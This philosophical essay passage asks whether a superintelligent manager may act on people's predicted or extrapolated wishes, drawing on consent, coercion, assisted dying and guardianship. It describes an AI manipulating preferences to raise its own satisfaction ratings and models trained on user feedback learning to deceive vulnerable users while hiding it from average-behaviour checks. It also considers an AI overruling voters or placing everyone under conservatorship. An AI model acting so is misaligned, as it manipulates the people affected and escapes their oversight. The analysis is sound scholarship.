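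Suppose a surgeon notices a growth on a patient's ovary during an operation and removes the ovary without her consent, and she thanks him when she wakes up. Her later consent gives her a reason not to complain, but it can't have permitted the removal, because she hadn't given it yet. It also depends partly on what he tells her, since she will be more grateful if he describes the growth as a likely cancer than if he says most such growths are harmless.

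When a surgeon finds a growth in a patient under anesthesia, her hypothetical consent is what she would have said if he had been able to ask. If the growth is bleeding and she will die within minutes, he may act on that hypothetical consent. If the growth can wait two weeks, he should close her up and ask her when she wakes, even if he is 95% sure of the answer. And if she told him beforehand to leave her ovaries alone, his guess about what she would say with more information doesn't entitle him to touch them.

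So doctors use hypothetical consent mainly as a stopgap, when a patient can't answer and the treatment can't wait. Guessing the wishes of someone who may never be able to answer is harder. As with the man at the bridge, a superintelligence could usually ask people what they want.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a hypothetical contract was not even a weak contract. If people would agree to an arrangement, there are probably good reasons for it, but then the manager can give them those reasons. David Enoch (2017) is more sympathetic to hypothetical consent. He distinguishes having the final say over your life from living in line with your deepest commitments, and thinks hypothetical consent can matter for the second even where it does nothing for the first. That gives the manager a good reason to consider what people would want, but not much reason to overrule them when they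 refuse.

The case for acting on predicted wishes is stronger for collective decisions than for individual ones, because no government could get everyone's actual consent to each new law. A defender of the manager can argue that an accurate prediction of what 60 million people would want on reflection is a better substitute for that consent than the votes of those who turned out, many of whom hadn't read the proposal. But voters, unlike a patient under anaesthetic, can say what they want. If the manager acts on its prediction after they have voted the other way, it is overruling them, even if it describes the decision as carrying out their wishes.

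### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of superintelligence, worked out the best-known version of the idea in 2004. He wanted a goal for a superintelligence that wouldn't require its programmers to write their own morality into it. He proposed that it find out what humanity would want under better conditions, which he called coherent extrapolated volition.

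It starts with one person at a time. Suppose a man may open one of two boxes, and he wants the diamond. He picks the left box, but the diamond is in the right one. In Yudkowsky's terms the man's decision is the left box and his volition is the right one. The machine would extrapolate much further than this, by predicting what people would want if they changed in four ways. Take the sheep farmer who hasn't spoken to his brother in twenty years:

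- He knows more. For example, he learns that his brother wrote to him every Christmas and that their mother hid the letters.
- He thinks faster, so he can follow arguments and consequences that would otherwise take him years.
- He is more the person he wishes he were. If he is ashamed of bearing grudges, the prediction gives his grudge less weight.
- He has "grown up farther together" with other people, so the prediction includes how his views would change through a long life among them.

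The machine also tracks how much to trust the result. Yudkowsky lists three problems: the predictions may vary widely, the farmer's wishes may contradict one another, and the conclusion may be far from anything he thinks now. The conclusion about the letters is close to the farmer's current thinking, because he would accept it as soon as someone told him. A conclusion he could accept only after decades of study is much further away.

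The machine then combines its predictions for everyone. It looks for wishes that many extrapolated people share and hold strongly, and that few others strongly oppose, rather than holding a vote or taking an average. It may act to prevent an engineered plague, for example, if nearly everyone would want that. If people remained divided over assisted dying however long they reflected, it would have no coherent wish to act on and would leave the matter to them. Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so a prediction that people would bitterly regret a step could fairly easily block that step.

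He guessed that the result would be modest, more like emergency first aid for civilisation than a plan for its future. He later clarified that he didn't intend it as the goal for the first advanced AI, because developers would need to be very good at giving an AI complicated goals before attempting this.

Under coherent extrapolated volition, the machine is supposed to stand back on contested questions. These include most of what legislatures argue about, so its role is narrower than managing human welfare. Standing back is easy to recommend on assisted dying, but harder when a manager controls the health budget. If residents remain divided over closing the clinic, standing back keeps it open and leaves less money for ambulances. Coherent extrapolated volition has no tie-breaking rule for budgets, so a manager that used it would have to add one or return such decisions to the council.

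### Would people on reflection refuse to lose control?

In January 2026 the economist Jakub Growiec argued that people who knew more would refuse to give up control of humanity's future. If he is right, a superintelligence that took final authority would violate the wishes it claimed to carry out.

Growiec starts from the view that people generally try to maximise control over their surroundings by surviving, gathering resources, using them efficiently and finding new ways to do all of this. (Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom first proposed these as aims that advanced AIs would share.) People don't collectively get what they want, because the powerful impose their wishes on others and because individually sensible choices can add up to a bad result, as in the public goods game. Humanity's extrapolated wishes are roughly what it would pursue without these obstacles and without ignorance or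 bias.

He thinks such wishes probably exist but that nobody can fully know them, because what people would want depends partly on technologies they can't yet foresee. People can come closer to knowing these wishes as they learn more, and he takes longer lives, greater safety and higher incomes as signs of movement in the right direction. Since these wishes grow out of individuals' drive for control, he concludes that humanity's survival and its control over its own future will always be central to them.

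His evidence doesn't establish this. He points out that these aims are useful for almost any ultimate goal, so pursuing them is weak evidence of what people ultimately want. They may want control the way they want money, for what it gets them. Airline passengers and surgical patients give up control when they expect a better result that way. But they expect to get it back, so their choices don't show that people would accept losing it permanently.

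Controlling your own life is also different from sharing control of humanity's future. A woman who cares a great deal about the first might gladly trade the second, which for her amounts to one vote among millions, for a manager that left her alone and cured her arthritis. And if nobody can fully know what people would want on reflection, it's hard to be confident about what they would want forever. Growiec believes people would refuse to lose control, but concedes that this is an intuition he can't prove. He also thinks that putting a superintelligence in charge would turn out well only if it carried out humanity's extrapolated wishes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that those wishes rule out having it in charge.

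A weaker claim would support much the same conclusion. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the machine needs broad agreement before it acts. If even a quarter of people would still strongly object to permanent rule by a superintelligence after a great deal of reflection, there would be no coherent wish for it. It seems quite likely that at least that many would object, though this too is a guess about people who have changed a lot.

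Growiec notes that the circle of people whose interests count widened most in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when economies needed skilled workers. He asks, but doesn't answer, whether it might shrink again once AI does the work. The extrapolated wishes might then cover only groups that contribute to the economy, which could leave out people who depend on others. Yudkowsky would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive, so nobody would be excluded for being unproductive. But including a disabled woman's wishes wouldn't guarantee that other people's extrapolated wishes would support her.

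### An idealised self may be a stranger

Suppose a woman with an intellectual disability works in a café and loves it. Someone who knew far more and thought far faster might find the job dull within a morning, but it isn't obvious why that person's tastes should decide anything for her.

Well before Yudkowsky wrote, Peter Railton (1986) had replied to this problem by proposing asking what the idealised self would want for the actual person in her actual circumstances, rather than for itself. The idealised woman would presumably see how happy the café makes the actual woman and want her to stay. This helps a great deal, but it relies on the idealised self's sympathy. David Sobel (1994) worried that a fully informed self might look back on an ordinary life as many people look on the prospect of severe brain damage, and think it barely worth living. Able-bodied people often underrate the lives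 of disabled people in a similar way.

Another reply is that the manager could predict what people would want if a few of their factual beliefs were corrected and their character stayed the same. They would then easily recognise the predicted wishes as their own, as the farmer does when he hears about the letters. But the manager could simply tell him about the letters and let him decide whether to ring his brother. There is usually no need to act on a prediction when so little has to be corrected, and a person has little reason to regard a prediction as hers if it assumes much larger changes. Acting on predictions looks most defensible in emergencies, when only a small correction is needed but there is no time to talk.

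*How long is the long reflection?* (Torges, 2026) explains why telling people the result of their own idealised reflection may not be enough. In 2018 the philosopher William MacAskill imagined humanity debating its values for perhaps 10,000 years. Torges has the impression that people in the field now take seriously the idea that AI could cut this to weeks or months. He thinks this idea conflates learning, which is coming to believe what is true, with becoming, which is changing what you value. AI could speed up learning enormously, but he thinks most of becoming has to happen at a human pace.

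Torges imagines an AI that simulates him many times and reports that he would lose his desire for revenge if he reflected more. He still wants revenge after hearing this, because being told where years of reflection would lead doesn't change him as the reflection itself would. Cappelen (2026), in *What Are Universities For When AI Can Think?*, makes a similar point about judgement in general, that nobody else can adopt a view on your behalf. It also doesn't help much if the AI predicts what Torges will choose after hearing the prediction. Either he would have chosen it anyway, or the AI caused the choice by predicting it and so decided for him.

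This seems right about many people and many values, but the line between learning and becoming is less sharp than Torges's argument requires. Some people stop eating meat the week they see a film about a slaughterhouse. A superintelligence would be good at finding the film that worked on each person, which would speed up becoming but also bring it close to manipulation. Torges would say that people then have to learn to tell whether an influence is serving them, as they do with friends and teachers. That would be harder with a superintelligence, because it would be cleverer than everyone who might warn them.

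If there are moral truths, an AI could speed up their discovery. Torges accepts this but adds that people might find such truths alien or abhorrent, and would still have to want to follow them. Whether people want to follow them arguably matters less for a collective decision, since a tax that prevents a famine does so even if the taxpayers don't care about the hungry. But the manager is then relying on being right, and can no longer say it is doing what the taxpayers want.

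### Different ways of reflecting may give different answers

What a person would want "on reflection" can depend on which method of reflection is chosen. Torges imagines an AI telling him that more reflection would make him want to maximise a particular crystalline structure, that more meditation would make him see the world as perfect as it is, and that deeper thought would lead him to replace everything he holds dear with supercomputers running quadrillions of happy minds. He can't act on all of this advice, and he follows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in thinking that no privileged procedure settles which to trust.

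What people would want if they knew more can depend on what they learn and in what order. Suppose the manager predicts that 700 of 1,000 residents would favour closing a county clinic after a year studying its accounts, but that 650 would favour keeping it open after a year driving neighbours to the next hospital. They would learn something true in either year. Residents who had done both might still disagree depending on which they did first, since people often interpret new evidence in light of what they already think.

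Yudkowsky tried to deal with this by proposing that the machine extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it to. But the machine needs an initial procedure to find out which procedure people would prefer, and a different initial procedure might lead to a different answer. Perhaps all sensible initial procedures would lead to the same answer, but nobody has shown that they would.

A more practical reply is to act only where several reasonable procedures agree. If studying the accounts and driving the neighbours both led people to want a second ambulance, the manager would have decent grounds for proposing one. This settles many easy cases and leaves the hard ones to the residents, who should probably decide them anyway. But the more procedures the manager takes seriously, the less it can do in people's name.

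### Consent that the manager has produced

In a thought experiment from online debates about AI, a benevolent superintelligence rewires everyone for permanent bliss. A defender of the idea says people needn't worry about being unhappy with this for long, since the machine can make them want it. Suppose the machine rewires people with a virus that spreads unnoticed. Nearly everyone would have refused if asked beforehand, but afterward nobody would want to go back, and everyone would vote for the change in a referendum.

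The virus would have produced the same votes on Friday even if it had been a disaster for everyone, so those votes prove nothing. People's later consent can't justify a change if the change itself caused them to consent.

The defender of bliss has a better argument from hypothetical consent. People who refuse bliss have never felt anything like it, so they may be mistaken, just as someone who had never been in much pain might wrongly agree to a year of torture. If they knew what the bliss was like, they might choose it. But they might only be able to know by undergoing it, and the experience could change what they want as well as what they know. A person could prefer ordinary life while living it and prefer bliss while feeling it, without being mistaken at either time. Giving her the experience to find out what she would want if she knew more would then mean applying the treatment before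 asking whether she wants it.

The case is harder for a virus that silently removes a genetic vulnerability to nicotine addiction and does nothing else. Many smokers already want to quit, so this virus, unlike the bliss virus, would give them something they wanted beforehand. But that is a reason to offer them the treatment rather than to infect everyone. If the manager can make a contagious version, it can almost certainly make a non-contagious one, which smokers who like smoking could turn down.

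A manager could change what people want without intending to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) shows that when an AI system can influence the preferences it is meant to satisfy, training methods that treat those preferences as fixed can reward it for changing them. In an invented example, a manager runs a county's doctors for five years and tries to maximise residents' total satisfaction, which they rate out of 10 each year. Residents want home visits, and would give the manager a 6 every year for providing them. The manager could instead spend the first year persuading them to prefer appointments by app. They would be annoyed and give it a 3 that year, but apps are cheap to run well, so they would give it a 9 in each of the other four years, for a total of 39 instead of 30.

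| | Total by residents' wishes at the time | Total by their original wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Home visits throughout | 30 | 30 |
| Persuasion, then apps | 39 | 11 |

The last figure is based on the assumption that people who still wanted home visits would have given the app a 2. The manager chooses persuasion, and its satisfaction figures look excellent.

If the manager looked only one year ahead, it would choose home visits, because 6 is more than 3. Carroll and colleagues think that shortening an AI's planning horizon can help, but only partly. Some kinds of influence bring immediate gains, and a manager that couldn't plan beyond a year would never train nurses, because the benefits come later.

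The alternative is to specify which wishes count. If only people's original wishes count, the manager will still give a man of forty what he wanted at fifteen. If only their final wishes count, it has a reason to release the bliss virus. It could use the wishes people would have had without its influence, which makes sense for a chatbot but not for a manager that runs the schools and hospitals, because nobody would have lived without its influence. Or it could make only changes that are improvements by both the old wishes and the new. That would rule out the virus, but also much schooling, which many eight-year-olds resent and many adults are glad of. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what such a system should aim at, and each either allowed unwanted influence or made the system too cautious.

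Later experiments show the problem arising in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while mostly behaving well with everyone else, which would make the manipulation hard to detect from their average behaviour. Other language models played the users, so the results are weak evidence of how often real people would fall for such tactics. But in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o far too flattering, and partly blamed a training signal based on users' ratings.

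No manager could avoid influencing people. A new library changes what its readers want, and nobody thinks the council manufactured their consent by building it. A rule that the manager's influence must still work when people know about it would help. The campaign for the app might pass if the manager admitted that apps were cheaper for it to run, but would fail if it depended on secretly making home visits hard to book. People put into permanent bliss by a virus wouldn't mind learning the cause afterwards, so the rule protects them only if the manager has to tell them beforehand and accept a refusal.

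## Coercion, pressure and people judged unable to decide

Asking people first and accepting a refusal protects only those who can refuse without serious harm. A man who can't get out of bed, wash or eat without help is free to turn his carer away, but he would then have to stay in bed without food. If the manager ran his care and attached a condition to it, he would almost certainly accept the condition. Whether that would be coercion depends largely on what he was already entitled to.

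### Threats, offers and what a person is entitled to

A robber who demands your wallet at gunpoint coerces you, and an employer who offers you a job normally doesn't. On the usual account, the robber makes a threat, because you will be worse off if you refuse, and the employer makes an offer, because you will be better off if you accept. This account needs a baseline against which to judge whether you are worse or better off.

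Suppose a care agency has a contract to visit a man at eight every morning but hasn't turned up for a month. Its director proposes to restart the visits if he stops complaining to the local paper. This is an offer compared with the past month, but compared with what the contract entitles him to, it is a threat to keep withholding the visits. The entitlement seems the better baseline, since otherwise an agency could turn any threat into an offer by first neglecting people for long enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer and Joseph Raz are among the philosophers who use a moral baseline, though Wertheimer thought that different questions might call for different baselines.

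A moral baseline protects people only if someone other than the proposer decides what they are entitled to. If the manager wrote the rules on home care, it could cut the man's entitlement to one visit a day and then offer him a second if he gave up cigarettes, which would count as generous under its own rules.

In *Coercive wage offers*, Zimmerman (1981) questioned whether coercion depends on rights. Robert Nozick had argued that an employer doesn't coerce a worker who must take a badly paid job or starve, because employers act within their rights. Zimmerman imagined a factory owner who kidnaps people, leaves them on an island, and offers them low wages when they would otherwise starve. A rival on the island, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes them the same offer. Zimmerman thought the kidnapper coerces them, because he is keeping them from something they would much prefer, while the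 rival only exploits them.

This helps us judge a manager that has become the only provider of care. If it stopped other agencies from opening, its conditions would be coercive in the same way as the kidnapper's. If the other agencies closed because everyone preferred the manager's service, as people preferred Williamson's humanoids, the manager would look more like the rival. The man in bed would have no other provider in either case, so he has reason to want a guarantee of care that doesn't depend on how he lost his alternatives.

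People who depend on others may also give way even when nobody has made their care conditional on agreement. Someone who needs help to use the toilet will hesitate to annoy the person who provides it. A manager that never meant to punish anybody could therefore still get many reluctant agreements, and wouldn't necessarily know which ones were reluctant. The best protection is probably to provide care whether or not people agree to the manager's other requests. A man who refuses his pills would risk becoming ill, but his carer would still come at the usual time.

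### How an option can do harm by being offered

An extra option can hurt even people who choose well and are free to ignore it, as the economist Thomas Schelling showed. If a union's members won't let their leader accept a pay cut, the employer knows that pressing him for one is pointless. If they give him the power to accept one, the employer may insist on it. He may then be right to accept, although he would have done better without the power.

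In *Against the Right to Die*, first published in 1992, the philosopher David Velleman applies this to assisted dying. He assumes that patients never make mistakes, so only those who would benefit from dying choose it, but he still thinks the right to choose would harm many patients because they could no longer stay alive by default. People don't normally ask one another to justify being alive. Once a patient has declined a doctor's offer of assisted death, though, being alive looks like the patient's choice, and others can ask for the reason.

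Pressure is hardest on people who are ill and dependent. The company of family and friends may be most of what still makes their lives good, and to keep it they need to seem reasonable. But their relatives carry much of the burden of keeping them alive, and dependent lives get little respect in the culture. Patients can feel this pressure even if nobody says anything, because they can guess what their relatives may be thinking.

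Suppose a woman's life is worth 10 to her if nobody raises the subject of choosing to die. If she is offered that choice and refuses, her family grows distant and her life is worth 2 to her. She values dying at 4. Once she has the offer, she correctly chooses to die, because 4 is better than 2, but the offer has left her 6 worse off. Asking beforehand whether she wants to hear about the option wouldn't help, because that question raises the same subject.

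Velleman denies that his argument is paternalistic. A paternalist withholds options because people might use them badly, whereas he wants to stop other people from harming patients by the options they offer. This seems right about the patients he wants to protect, but less obviously right about a patient who asks for help to die and is refused it to protect them. Velleman accepts that if people had a moral right to end their lives, bad side effects wouldn't justify denying it. He doesn't think they have this right, and readers who think they do can accept everything he says about pressure and still reject his conclusion.

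He accepts euthanasia in some cases. He would let doctors offer it but never require them to, because no general rule could specify which patients the offer would harm. At times he favours having no policy and leaving the existing barriers unenforced, although he expects readers to find this scandalous.

Velleman thinks no rule can offer death only to patients who would be glad of the choice. A superintelligence might be able to, by predicting how each patient and family would react. But people would learn how it decided, and a patient who received an offer would then infer that the best judge in the world thought she might be better off dead. That would probably put more pressure on her than a leaflet sent to everybody. If the superintelligence never raised the subject itself and gave the same information to anyone who asked, it would lose some accuracy but avoid giving patients that impression.

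In *Devil's Offers*, a blog post from December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to offers for a different reason. He discusses *The Golden Age*, a novel by John C. Wright in which very capable machines will sell people almost any change to their own minds, and nobody may stop adults from ruining themselves. One weak moment can do permanent damage, so people must be on guard all their lives. Yudkowsky would let people do dangerous things through their own efforts but not give them the means. Someone who wanted to alter her own brain might have to learn the neuroscience first. He is prepared to accept that a benevolent superintelligence might not offer certain choices.

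Unlike Velleman, Yudkowsky worries about mistakes, so his argument is paternalistic, although declining to sell something interferes less than banning it. His test also isn't very good at identifying people who will choose well. One reader pointed out that knowing how to make a change is easier than knowing how to correct it. Another recalled that the novel already contains a remedy, a contract in which people appoint someone to keep them away from addictions and bad mental alterations, by force if necessary. Signing it once, while their resolve was strong, would protect them when it later weakened.

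For temptations, such a contract seems better than letting the manager silently decide what to leave out, because the person chooses the protection and knows about it. It wouldn't help Velleman's patient, because she would have to ask not to hear about assisted dying, and her family could then wonder why.

### What happened where assisted dying is legal

Oregon has allowed doctors to prescribe lethal drugs since 1997, but only to adults they expect to die within six months. The Dutch law, in force since 2002, requires unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, and sets no limit on life expectancy. Opponents in both places feared that doctors and families would push the weakest people towards death.

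In *Legal physician-assisted dying in Oregon and the Netherlands*, Margaret Battin and colleagues (2007) used records from both places to compare people who had an assisted death with the wider population. They found no evidence of higher rates among the elderly, women, poor people, those with little education, people with physical disabilities or psychiatric illness, or ethnic minorities. Of the groups they studied, only people with AIDS had a higher rate. Those who used the laws were, on the whole, relatively privileged.

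This is good evidence against the prediction that legal assisted dying would mostly kill the poor and the marginalised, but weaker evidence about pressure. Ilora Finlay and Rob George replied in 2011 that such categories leave out much of what makes people vulnerable, since a well-educated man with a good pension can still be desperately lonely. Oregon's law also excludes disabled people who aren't dying, so Oregon's figures can't show what would happen if they were eligible.

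Canada's 2016 assisted dying law required that a patient's natural death be reasonably foreseeable. Jean Truchon, who had cerebral palsy, and Nicole Gladu, who had post-polio syndrome, challenged that requirement in a Quebec court and won in 2019. Parliament removed it in 2021. Health Canada counted 15,343 assisted deaths in 2023. In 622 of these, about 4%, the person's natural death wasn't reasonably foreseeable. About 47% of that group reported isolation or loneliness as part of their suffering, compared with about 21% of the others. Nearly half of each group said they felt like a burden. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that 29% of people in Ontario who had an assisted death when their natural death wasn't foreseeable had lived in the province's poorest areas, which hold 20% of its population.

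These figures are worrying, but long illness makes people poor and lonely whether or not they want to die. It would be fairer to compare these patients with people who had similar illnesses but didn't ask for help to die. Patients could also report more than one kind of suffering, so we can't tell from the figures how many would have wanted to live if they had felt less of a burden.

Death records also can't test Velleman's main claim, because they don't identify patients who hear about the option, refuse it and feel for the rest of their lives that they have to justify staying alive. To find these patients, researchers would have to survey ill and disabled people before and after a change in the law.

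In March 2025 the UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recommended that Canada repeal the 2021 extension. It also opposed extending eligibility to people whose only condition is a mental illness, a change Parliament had voted in 2024 to postpone until March 2027. The committee's recommendations don't bind Canada. Laws passed in Delaware and Illinois in 2025 follow Oregon's model and require a terminal illness, so they exclude the people the committee was most concerned about.

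Disabled people have campaigned on both sides. Groups such as Not Dead Yet and Inclusion Canada argue that the state tries to prevent a healthy person's death when that person wants to die, and that it shouldn't respond to the same wish from a disabled person by offering an assisted death. They also point out that many people wait far longer for a carer or an accessible flat than they would for an assisted death. If the state owes a woman home care and hasn't provided it, an offer to help her die resembles the care agency's proposal, because the state has wrongly put her in the position from which she is choosing.

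Truchon and Gladu's side replies that this treats competent adults as too fragile to know their own minds. Truchon had lost the use of his last working limb and had thought about his decision for years. Their side argues that refusing him an option open to dying patients was paternalistic and rather insulting, because it assumed that his disability made him easy to pressure. The judge agreed that assessors should consider vulnerability person by person instead of attributing it to a whole group.

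Whether the refusal is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. If a legislature refuses Truchon because he might be giving in to pressure, it is acting for his own good against his will. If it believes he is choosing freely but refuses him so that others won't feel pressure, it is asking him to go on suffering for their sake. That isn't paternalism towards him, but it needs at least as strong a justification. I find it hard to see how one rule could be fair to both Truchon and Velleman's patient. A state that wants to allow assisted dying for people who aren't near death should at least guarantee them care first, because that removes one source of pressure without taking anything away from Truchon.

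### Legal capacity and the dispute over guardianship

Many laws give choices only to people who can make them. Legal capacity is the recognised power to make decisions with legal effect, such as signing a lease, refusing an operation or getting married. Under guardianship, a court takes some or all of that power from an adult and gives it to someone else, who traditionally decides in the adult's best interests.

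Article 12 of the UN disability convention, adopted in 2006, provides that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all areas of life. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 1* (2014), interprets this as requiring states to abolish guardianship. The committee distinguishes legal capacity, which everybody has, from mental capacity, a person's decision-making skill, which varies with circumstances. In its view, poor decision-making skills never justify removing legal capacity.

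Suppose a woman with Down's syndrome wants to spend all her savings, £2,000, on a trip to hear a singer she loves. The committee describes three ways in which states take such decisions away:

- By status: she has Down's syndrome, so she can't decide.
- By outcome: the trip is a foolish use of the money, so she can't decide.
- By function: she can't explain what the trip will do to her savings, so she can't decide.

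The committee rejects all of them. It argues that states apply functional tests mainly to disabled people, and that nobody can measure the inner workings of a mind as accurately as the tests require. It wants supported decision-making instead. The woman might choose a friend to go through the figures with her, and the state might require her bank to explain the account in words she could follow. She could still go, because the committee also protects "the right to take risks and make mistakes."

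Critics have concentrated on three kinds of case, one of which is unconsciousness. A man in a coma can't make a decision for others to support. The committee says that when real efforts haven't revealed what someone wants, others should act on the best interpretation of his will and preferences, not on his best interests. This is a real change, because doctors must ask what he cared about instead of what is good for patients in general, but somebody else still decides for him. When Peru abolished most guardianship for disabled adults in 2018, it kept an exception for people in a coma who hadn't already named a supporter.

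Severe delusions present a harder case, as when a man with diabetes refuses insulin because he believes his doctors have poisoned it. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in 2015 that the committee's position could leave people like him untreated, and that they could lose their health or their lives as a result. The psychiatrist George Szmukler suggests separating will from preference, which the committee treats as one. The man's preference today is to refuse, but his will, meaning the commitments he has held for most of his life, may be to stay alive. If so, treating him respects his will. The idea is attractive when the illness is recent and the man's earlier wishes are clear. But it also gives the person who interprets his will a good deal of power, which was Berlin's complaint about appeals to a "real" self.

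A nephew might exploit his aunt by befriending her and persuading her to sign over her house. The committee asks for safeguards against undue influence, which it recognises by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. A court could cancel the gift on those grounds, as it could for anybody, without restricting the aunt's legal capacity. That deals with many such cases, but not with an aunt who knows that her nephew is greedy and wants him to have the house anyway. Perhaps she should be free to give it to him.

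The committee's argument is strongest against the status and outcome tests, but I think the critics are right that somebody must sometimes decide for another person. The committee hasn't softened its position. In 2025 it recommended that North Korea abolish guardianship and all forms of substituted decision-making (International Disability Alliance, 2025). Several states have accepted Article 12 only in part. When Canada joined the convention in 2010, for example, it reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making.

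A superintelligence would make much better support possible. It might work out what a man who has never spoken is trying to express, or explain a mortgage in terms that almost anyone could follow, and far fewer people would then seem to need a guardian. It would also be more capable of undue influence than any relative. A social worker can look for the committee's signs of undue influence, but a very skilful persuader could avoid leaving any.

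### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Doctors who have to act on the best interpretation of a patient's wishes usually ask the family for one. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies that asked patients about treatment in hypothetical illnesses and asked the relatives and others who would speak for them to predict the answers. These surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want treatment 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand.

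Some patients who cannot make their own decisions have nobody close to them who can decide on their behalf. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) cites research by the sociologist Karl Pillemer in which about one in four American adults reported being estranged from a close family member, and notes that a growing share of older people die with no relative present or reachable. It imagines a man called Brad who loses nearly all his language and understanding after living with an AI companion, Amer, for thirty years. Someone has to decide when he should go into a hospice, or whether he should have a blood transfusion with a 60% chance of helping. The paper suggests that Amer would be best placed to judge, because it knows his personality and preferences.

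Ethicists have for years discussed simpler versions of this, called patient preference predictors, which estimate what a patient would want from what similar people, such as those of the same age and sex, say they want. Early work suggested that even a crude rule could predict a patient's wishes about as well as relatives do. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's own writing, messages and past medical choices to make its predictions specific to that patient.

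A predictor could be accurate overall and still fail people whose wishes differ from the majority's. Suppose 75 of 100 patients would want a ventilator and 25 wouldn't. A predictor that always answers yes is right 75% of the time, more often than relatives are, but it is wrong about every patient who would refuse. People with unusual values would fare worst, including many disabled people, whose wish to go on living often surprises those who aren't disabled. A useful test would therefore report accuracy separately for people who disagree with the majority.

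Testers generally check the predictions against what healthy or mildly ill people say about illnesses they haven't had. People often adapt to conditions they once dreaded, so a system could predict those answers perfectly and still be wrong about what a patient with the illness wants. Relatives can make the same mistake, but they can at least see how the patient reacts to things like a visit from his daughter.

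Even perfect predictions wouldn't settle who should decide. Christina Puchalski and colleagues reported in 2000 that more than 70% of the elderly or seriously ill American hospital patients they studied would rather have their family and doctor decide about resuscitation than have their own stated preferences followed. Many presumably knew that relatives make mistakes, but they may have trusted their families to respond to things the patients couldn't foresee, or wanted to spare them the feeling of having had no part in the decision. It would be sensible to let people say in advance whether they want a machine's prediction used, and how much it should count against their family's view. For patients who have nobody to speak for them and left no instructions, a well-tested predictor would probably be better than a doctor who had just met them.

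### When every adult looks incapable

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines a very intelligent AI that places the whole human race under conservatorship, the American term for guardianship of an adult, because people left to themselves would decide worse. The paper uses the case of the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her affairs under a court order for most of the period from 2008 to 2021, to show how disempowering conservatorship feels even when the decisions are in the person's interest. The case is better evidence about bad guardians than about good ones, since Spears accused her father of abusing the arrangement.

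Spears could get out of her conservatorship by asking a judge to end it, and the judge could understand what her father had done. Rost thinks trusteeship theories of government are the most favorable to rule by a superintelligence, because a trustee can have authority over people who never chose it, provided that it serves their interests and they can remove it. But nobody above the superintelligence could act as the judge. A human court would understand the case far less well than the guardian it was reviewing, and by that guardian's standard the judge would need a guardian too.

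Courts and hospitals treat capacity as a threshold, so an adult who meets it may decide for themselves even if someone else would decide better. Estlund also treats it this way when he denies that a gap in ability, however large, lets one adult take over a competent adult's choices. Under the argument for a universal conservatorship, people may decide for themselves only if nobody available would decide better. That standard would already allow surgeons to overrule most of their patients.

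Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, points out that the ability to decide comes in degrees and no fact about a person's mind determines how much is enough, so setting the threshold for competence is a value judgement. In practice, doctors require more ability when more is at stake, so a confused patient may choose her lunch but not refuse a blood transfusion. Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, also ties the threshold to risk. He argues that people earn a right against interference by showing that they can acquire knowledge, find means to their ends, and form and revise a plan of life, each to a level that depends on how risky the decision is.

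Den Hartogh considers a simple rule under which a person gets authority to decide once others have more reason to rely on that person's judgement of his or her interests than on their own judgement. This works tolerably between a doctor and a patient, but nobody would ever meet that standard compared with a superintelligence. His own reasons for rejecting the rule are that being overruled damages people's self-respect and their trust in those who care for them, and that deciding for oneself has value even when it leads to worse decisions. He would weigh these considerations, and how central the choice is to the person's life, against the risk of harm. On his view a superintelligence's better judgement matters but isn't automatically decisive. It might still prevail quite often when the stakes are high, so someone who wants a guaranteed area of freedom will prefer Roberts's fixed right.

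Choosing whose competence to test also poses a practical danger. Den Hartogh notes that doctors presume patients competent, and so tend to investigate only those who refuse what the doctor recommends. The philosopher Mark Wicclair argued that a person who isn't competent to refuse a treatment can't be competent to accept it either, since both are the same choice. A manager that examined only people who rejected its advice would break this rule and find incapacity only among those who disagreed with it. Agreeing would then become the easiest way to stay out of guardianship. The manager should test both people who accept its advice and people who reject it, or test neither group.

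In a passage quoted in Hanson's *Future Incompetence* (2009), the bioethicist Daniel Wikler observes that some people with mild intellectual disabilities manage well on certain farms but become incompetent when they move to the city, because the majority has arranged the city to suit itself. He concludes that people with engineered intelligence could likewise take away everyone else's rights for humanitarian reasons. Hanson, an economist, uses this argument to test paternalists, who ought to accept for themselves what they would impose on others.

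*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) replies that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people, but doesn't let enhanced people restrict those of normal ones. This is a good reply if competence is a fixed level of ability, since ordinary adults would still be above it after smarter minds appeared. Wikler's farm shows that the level isn't entirely fixed. An adult who can manage her money today might be unable to in an economy where every contract ran to ten thousand clauses and changed hourly, and she would then count as incompetent even though nobody had raised the standard.

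But then it matters who made the contracts so complicated. The majority in Wikler's city could say that simpler arrangements would leave them worse off in some way. A superintelligence that managed the economy would choose how hard ordinary life was, and could make its contracts short. The UN committee's examples of support include a rule requiring banks to provide information in a form that disabled customers can understand, so that they can act for themselves. If people put a welfare manager under a similar rule, it couldn't cite their confusion as a reason to take over until it had tried to simplify their affairs.

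## Aggregate wellbeing and the people who cost more to help

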